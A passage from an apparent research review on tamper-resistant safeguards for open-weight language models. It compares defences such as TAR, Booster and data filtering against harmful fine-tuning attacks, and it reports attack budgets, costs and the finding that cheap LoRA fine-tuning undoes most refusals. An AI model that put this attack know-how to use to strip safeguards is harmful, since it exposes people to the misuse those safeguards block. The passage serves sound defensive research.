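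| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | The link between harmful and ordinary training at the released weights | SEAM, SDD |

R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. R specifies the desired state of the attacked model. The method is an anchoring defence if R rewards refusals, and aims at self-destruction if R rewards a ruined model. L_couple trains the model so that progress on harmful data damages its ordinary performance. The fifteenth method, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead.

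The classification is rough. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the robust region but discuss it under look-ahead, and Antibody's flatness term would fit either category. They also state that every defence in the survey includes a capability loss term, although the published objectives of Vaccine and Booster have none. LoX, which involves no training, fits its template only loosely.

They argue from the templates that enough training will move the model beyond whatever the defender prepared for, where the protection no longer applies. The defender has to finalise the weights before release, while the attacker sees those weights and then decides how long to train. Each template protects the model only against something finite, such as a set of small changes or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection afterwards.

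The other steps do not fully support the last one. If the weights leave the region that the training covered, the defender no longer has a reason to expect protection, but the protection may continue. In the developers' own tests, MLAC and TAR both held against attacks much longer than the ones simulated in training. The longest attacks on SEAM ended in a collapsed model, even though SEAM trains only the gradients at the released weights. An attack may also fail to leave the region, because gradient descent can stall.

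A more basic difficulty is that the same argument would apply to a defence that worked, because every defence trained in finite time contains a finite model of the attacker. So we can't use the argument to predict which defences will fail, or when.

A large enough training budget is certain to defeat the protection, but that budget may have to be close to what the original training took, and the usual definitions of tamper resistance exclude attacks that large. Showing that protection must fail within a realistic budget would require a proof that an attacker can reach a harmful and capable model within that budget from any weights the defender could choose. Rosati and colleagues proved something like this for defences that raise the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs, but the four templates come with no such proof.

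The argument therefore shows that these defences aren't guaranteed to work beyond what their training covered. Separately, the experiments show that most of the six tested methods failed. They don't establish that the models failed because their weights left a protected region, since Zloczower and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, and a defence that was weak from the start would produce similar curves.

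### Attacks tuned by search

Attackers have options besides training for longer. In their TamperBench experiments, Hossain and colleagues used a search program to choose each attack's settings. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which developers had added a defence. Six of the attacks were forms of harmful fine-tuning, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, and one altered its internal activations without training. The program tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They then kept the setting that gave the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth.

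This measures safety and ability together, and it tests every defence against an attack tuned to the defended model. Choosing the highest of 40 scores will slightly exaggerate harmfulness, because some of the variation is luck, but it does the same for undefended models.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The most effective form of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain LoRA fine-tuning reached 0.81, so an attacker would gain little from knowing the more elaborate methods.

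Of the five defended versions of Llama-3, TAR did best in the worst case, with a highest StrongREJECT score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45% for the original. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT partly measures ability, some of TAR's apparent resistance may reflect a less capable model.

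Hossain and colleagues also trained seven alignment-stage defences themselves, using the default settings from the original papers. They applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 models in addition to those in the main comparison. CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune are further methods that developers apply before release.

| Defence | Average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks | Other effects |
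|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.85 undefended | No effect on the other two models |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro on the Llama models fell from 38–46% to 7–9% before any attack |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | – |

These results are hardly enough to rank the methods. TAR has a small advantage on one model, and four of the methods do practically no better or worse than no defence. The scores for CTRL and T-Vaccine look contradictory, since a model that does no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro should struggle to give specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. Problems with the answer format may explain part of the drop in MMLU-Pro scores, as they did for TAR.

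The limit on lost ability is also less strict for a damaged model, because it is relative to the defended model's own score before the attack. If that score is 8%, the attacker only has to keep it at about 7%. A developer who reads only the harmfulness scores could mistake such a model for a partly successful defence.

Default settings may put a defence at a disadvantage on a model its developers never tried. Hossain and colleagues therefore also used the search program to tune two defences, Booster and a version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code. They chose the settings that worked best against a reduced attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched again for the strongest attacks on the tuned defences. Against the reduced attack, tuning helped a lot in some cases. Tuned Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56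 to 0.41. The tuned version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's ability less than the default one did.

None of this carried over to the full-strength LoRA attack, after which every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. The tuning used only the reduced attack, so settings chosen against the full attack might do better. The experiment supports using a well-tuned Booster for fine-tuning services but not for open weights.

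TamperBench ranks TAR low, but it tests refusals, whereas TAR's strongest results concern hazardous knowledge. The ranking is therefore not direct evidence about the 500-step claim. The main independent evidence on that claim is still the work of Qi and colleagues, which covers one subject and one model.

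## How much resistance would be enough

How long a safeguard has to survive depends on attackers' resources and on which models they could use instead. Papers on these defences use at least three standards of success, and the same result can meet one and fail another.

### Three standards of success

The strictest standard, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls strong resistance, requires the model's harmfulness to stay at or below a limit φ after any number of training steps. No safeguard in freely editable weights can guarantee this against an attacker who can train indefinitely. The paper suggests cryptographic methods that prevent anyone from changing the weights without authorisation, but a model protected this way would no longer be openly modifiable.

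Under the second standard, which Henderson and colleagues set for MLAC, a released model is resistant enough if an attacker would rather start from scratch than use it. The resistance required is finite but still very high for a language model, because random weights are such a poor starting point.

The third standard requires only that attacks within a stated budget fail. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this weak resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues use this standard for TAR and give a budget of 500 steps as an example.

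Suppose a model withstands every attack of 500 steps but complies with harmful requests after 600. It fails the first standard, and it fails the second because 600 steps take far less compute than training a language model. But it meets the third if the budget is 500 steps. Nguyen and colleagues claim only this third kind of success for BECON, which they attacked with purely harmful data, as an open-weight attacker might. They conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and that stronger resistance reduces the model's overall performance.

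The limit φ matters as much as the budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. Under a weaker test, the defended model only has to end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, and the paper doesn't regard passing that test as a real defence. Many results in earlier sections, including Booster's, show only this weaker kind of success.

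### Steps, examples and hours

Casper and colleagues report in their March 2026 review that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best. With methods that last longer, the model tends to lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

These two figures use different units. Hossain and colleagues describe both as steps, which makes the gap look larger than it does in the review. The number of examples an attack processes is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size, so 300 steps with a batch size of 64 process 19,200 examples. The review's figures alone therefore don't show how far developers have overstated their results. TAR is a clearer case, because its developers first claimed resistance to thousands of steps and now claim hundreds.

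*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of earlier attacks that tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge. The table shows two of those attacks alongside the paper's own and the one that Zloczower and colleagues used against refusals.

| Attack | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, including repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | Up to 64,000 |
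| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | Up to 64,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The first two totals are upper limits, since the largest batch and the most steps may come from different experiments. Even so, the attacks rank differently by steps than by examples. O'Brien and colleagues' attack has 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues' but may process only 2.5 times as many examples. Examples also differ in length and content, so neither count reliably measures effort.

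Computing time is easier to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or at most 34 processor-hours each. Training the model had taken about 15,632 processor-hours on the similar H100. An attack of 10,000 steps therefore used about 0.2% as much processor time as the original training, far below the second standard. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100 and the training about $47,000.

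Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack took much longer than that, but its cost would still deter few people. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more. Raising the requirement from 100 steps to 1,000 would mostly just make such an attacker wait longer.

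Data may be a more serious obstacle. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good data for a harmful purpose could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time. They acknowledge that nobody knows how closely the effort spent on a dataset relates to an attack's success. The need for data protects specialised knowledge much better than it protects refusals. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo much of the refusal training in their models, and public collections such as BeaverTails contain thousands.

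An attack also has to succeed only once, because whoever breaks a safeguard can publish the modified weights, and everyone else can download them without training anything. A safeguard designed to withstand a typical misuser's resources therefore protects a model only until someone with more resources publishes a modified copy.

### Knowledge the model never acquired

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning hazardous biology in the first place. Their filter checks every document in the original training data for 6,178 specialist terms. A small classifier then decides whether to remove each document that contains at least two of the terms. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes all of these documents. The two-stage filter adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

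The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the strict filter in the main phase and the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues had to be careful in measuring how little the filtered models knew, because choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and other models could answer 32% of them from the answer options alone. After they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones scored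 at chance. These shortcuts also make the WMDP results for TAR harder to interpret, since an attack can raise a model's score by improving its test-taking without restoring any biological knowledge.

The attacks trained the models on biology papers related to WMDP, using 305 million tokens in total. Two attacks changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

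Those other safeguards were representation rerouting, alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate to train, and had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged fluency in earlier tests. They consider the combined method similar to TAR, but its adversary changes activations, whereas TAR simulates fine-tuning of the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't directly compare filtering with defences that simulate fine-tuning.

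A defence that only moves the weights to a worse starting point for an attacker may leave hazardous facts in the model, but if the model never learned those facts, the attacker has to supply them. This difference is clearer in another test, where O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless text from Wikipedia, much as Qi and colleagues used harmless text to test RepNoise. Representation rerouting quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

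In the tests by Rosati and colleagues described earlier, however, a model trained on strongly filtered data scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions after about 126 steps. Their learning rate was no higher than O'Brien and colleagues', so faster training doesn't explain the difference. The difference might come from the attack data or the choice of questions, because O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and excluded questions that models could guess. Until someone runs both attacks on the same model and scores them in the same way, the 10,000-step figure is evidence of resistance to one kind of attack.

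Filtering also has limits that more careful filtering can't remove:

- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when they received the abstract containing the answer. Representation rerouting prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, but not for a general willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights whose training data had excluded toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and prompts containing several harmful examples broke it more easily.
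- A developer has to filter before the main training begins, so an existing model can't benefit without retraining.

The second limit means filtering can't replace Vaccine, Booster or the other methods that protect refusals. It is mainly an alternative to TAR's restriction on hazardous knowledge. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks through prompts and activations, but at most slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

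It is also unclear how well filtering works in more capable models. Even without filtering, O'Brien and colleagues' model scored only 43% on biology questions whose answers are hard to guess, compared with 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, who suggest that success may depend on details of the filter, which developers' reports often omit.

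### When another model will do

A defence cannot make an attack cost more than switching to another model would. If breaking a defended model costs $10,000, but modifying an equally capable undefended one costs $100, the attacker needs only $100. Henderson and colleagues made the same point about restricted access, which malicious users can get around if an equally capable model is openly available.

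Such alternatives are easy to find. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Many are probably less capable than the leading models, so the count doesn't show that every defended model has an equal substitute. But Casper also said that new open-weight models with frontier capabilities were arriving every few weeks.

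Tamper resistance is therefore most valuable in a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model has. Even then, it helps only until another developer releases an undefended model with the same ability. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard on the first open model to reach a given level might matter for months, if it lasts that long.

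The availability of other models matters less when the damage is accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service still benefits if the refusals survive, but it also needs to be able to train the model for its own purposes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that if a defence also blocks harmless training, people with no bad intentions will have a reason to remove it.

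### Larger models

The published tests also provide little evidence about models of the size for which these defences would matter most. Hossain and colleagues' main experiments covered models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues used a model with 6.9 billion. Some tests used larger models, with up to 27 billion weights in AntiDote's case, but the leading open-weight models were already well beyond this range by 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 15 times as many weights as an 8-billion-weight model, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, has more than 80 times as many.

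Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Neither larger model had a special defence, so these runs don't show whether any defence works better or worse at that size.

A larger model could help either the attacker or the developer. Each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model, but so does each step of the developer's simulated attacks. Larger models may also learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues raise this as an open question for filtering, since such models might need a more thorough filter. Learning more from each example could also reduce the number of harmful examples an attacker needs.

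### What developers report at release

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Six reports mention selecting training data for safety, though some of them are describing later training stages. None mentions tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model through fine-tuning before release, in work by Wallace and colleagues. Reports for several widely used image and video generators mention neither tamper-resistant training nor tests of tampering.

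The survey covers releases up to October 2025, and a developer's silence doesn't prove that it did nothing. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use these methods, may use them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. The last explanation fits the outside tests. O'Brien and colleagues' reasons for leaving out TAR would also make a developer hesitate. Commercial incentives are weak too, because the developer pays for the defence and gets only limited resistance.

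Government involvement is easier to document in research than in release decisions. Several of O'Brien's co-authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 overview by the institute that includes tamper-resistant training among the safeguards for open-weight models. They found no standard procedure for testing how well a model withstands tampering, so a developer who claims tamper resistance still chooses the attacks, the budget and the acceptable level of harm.
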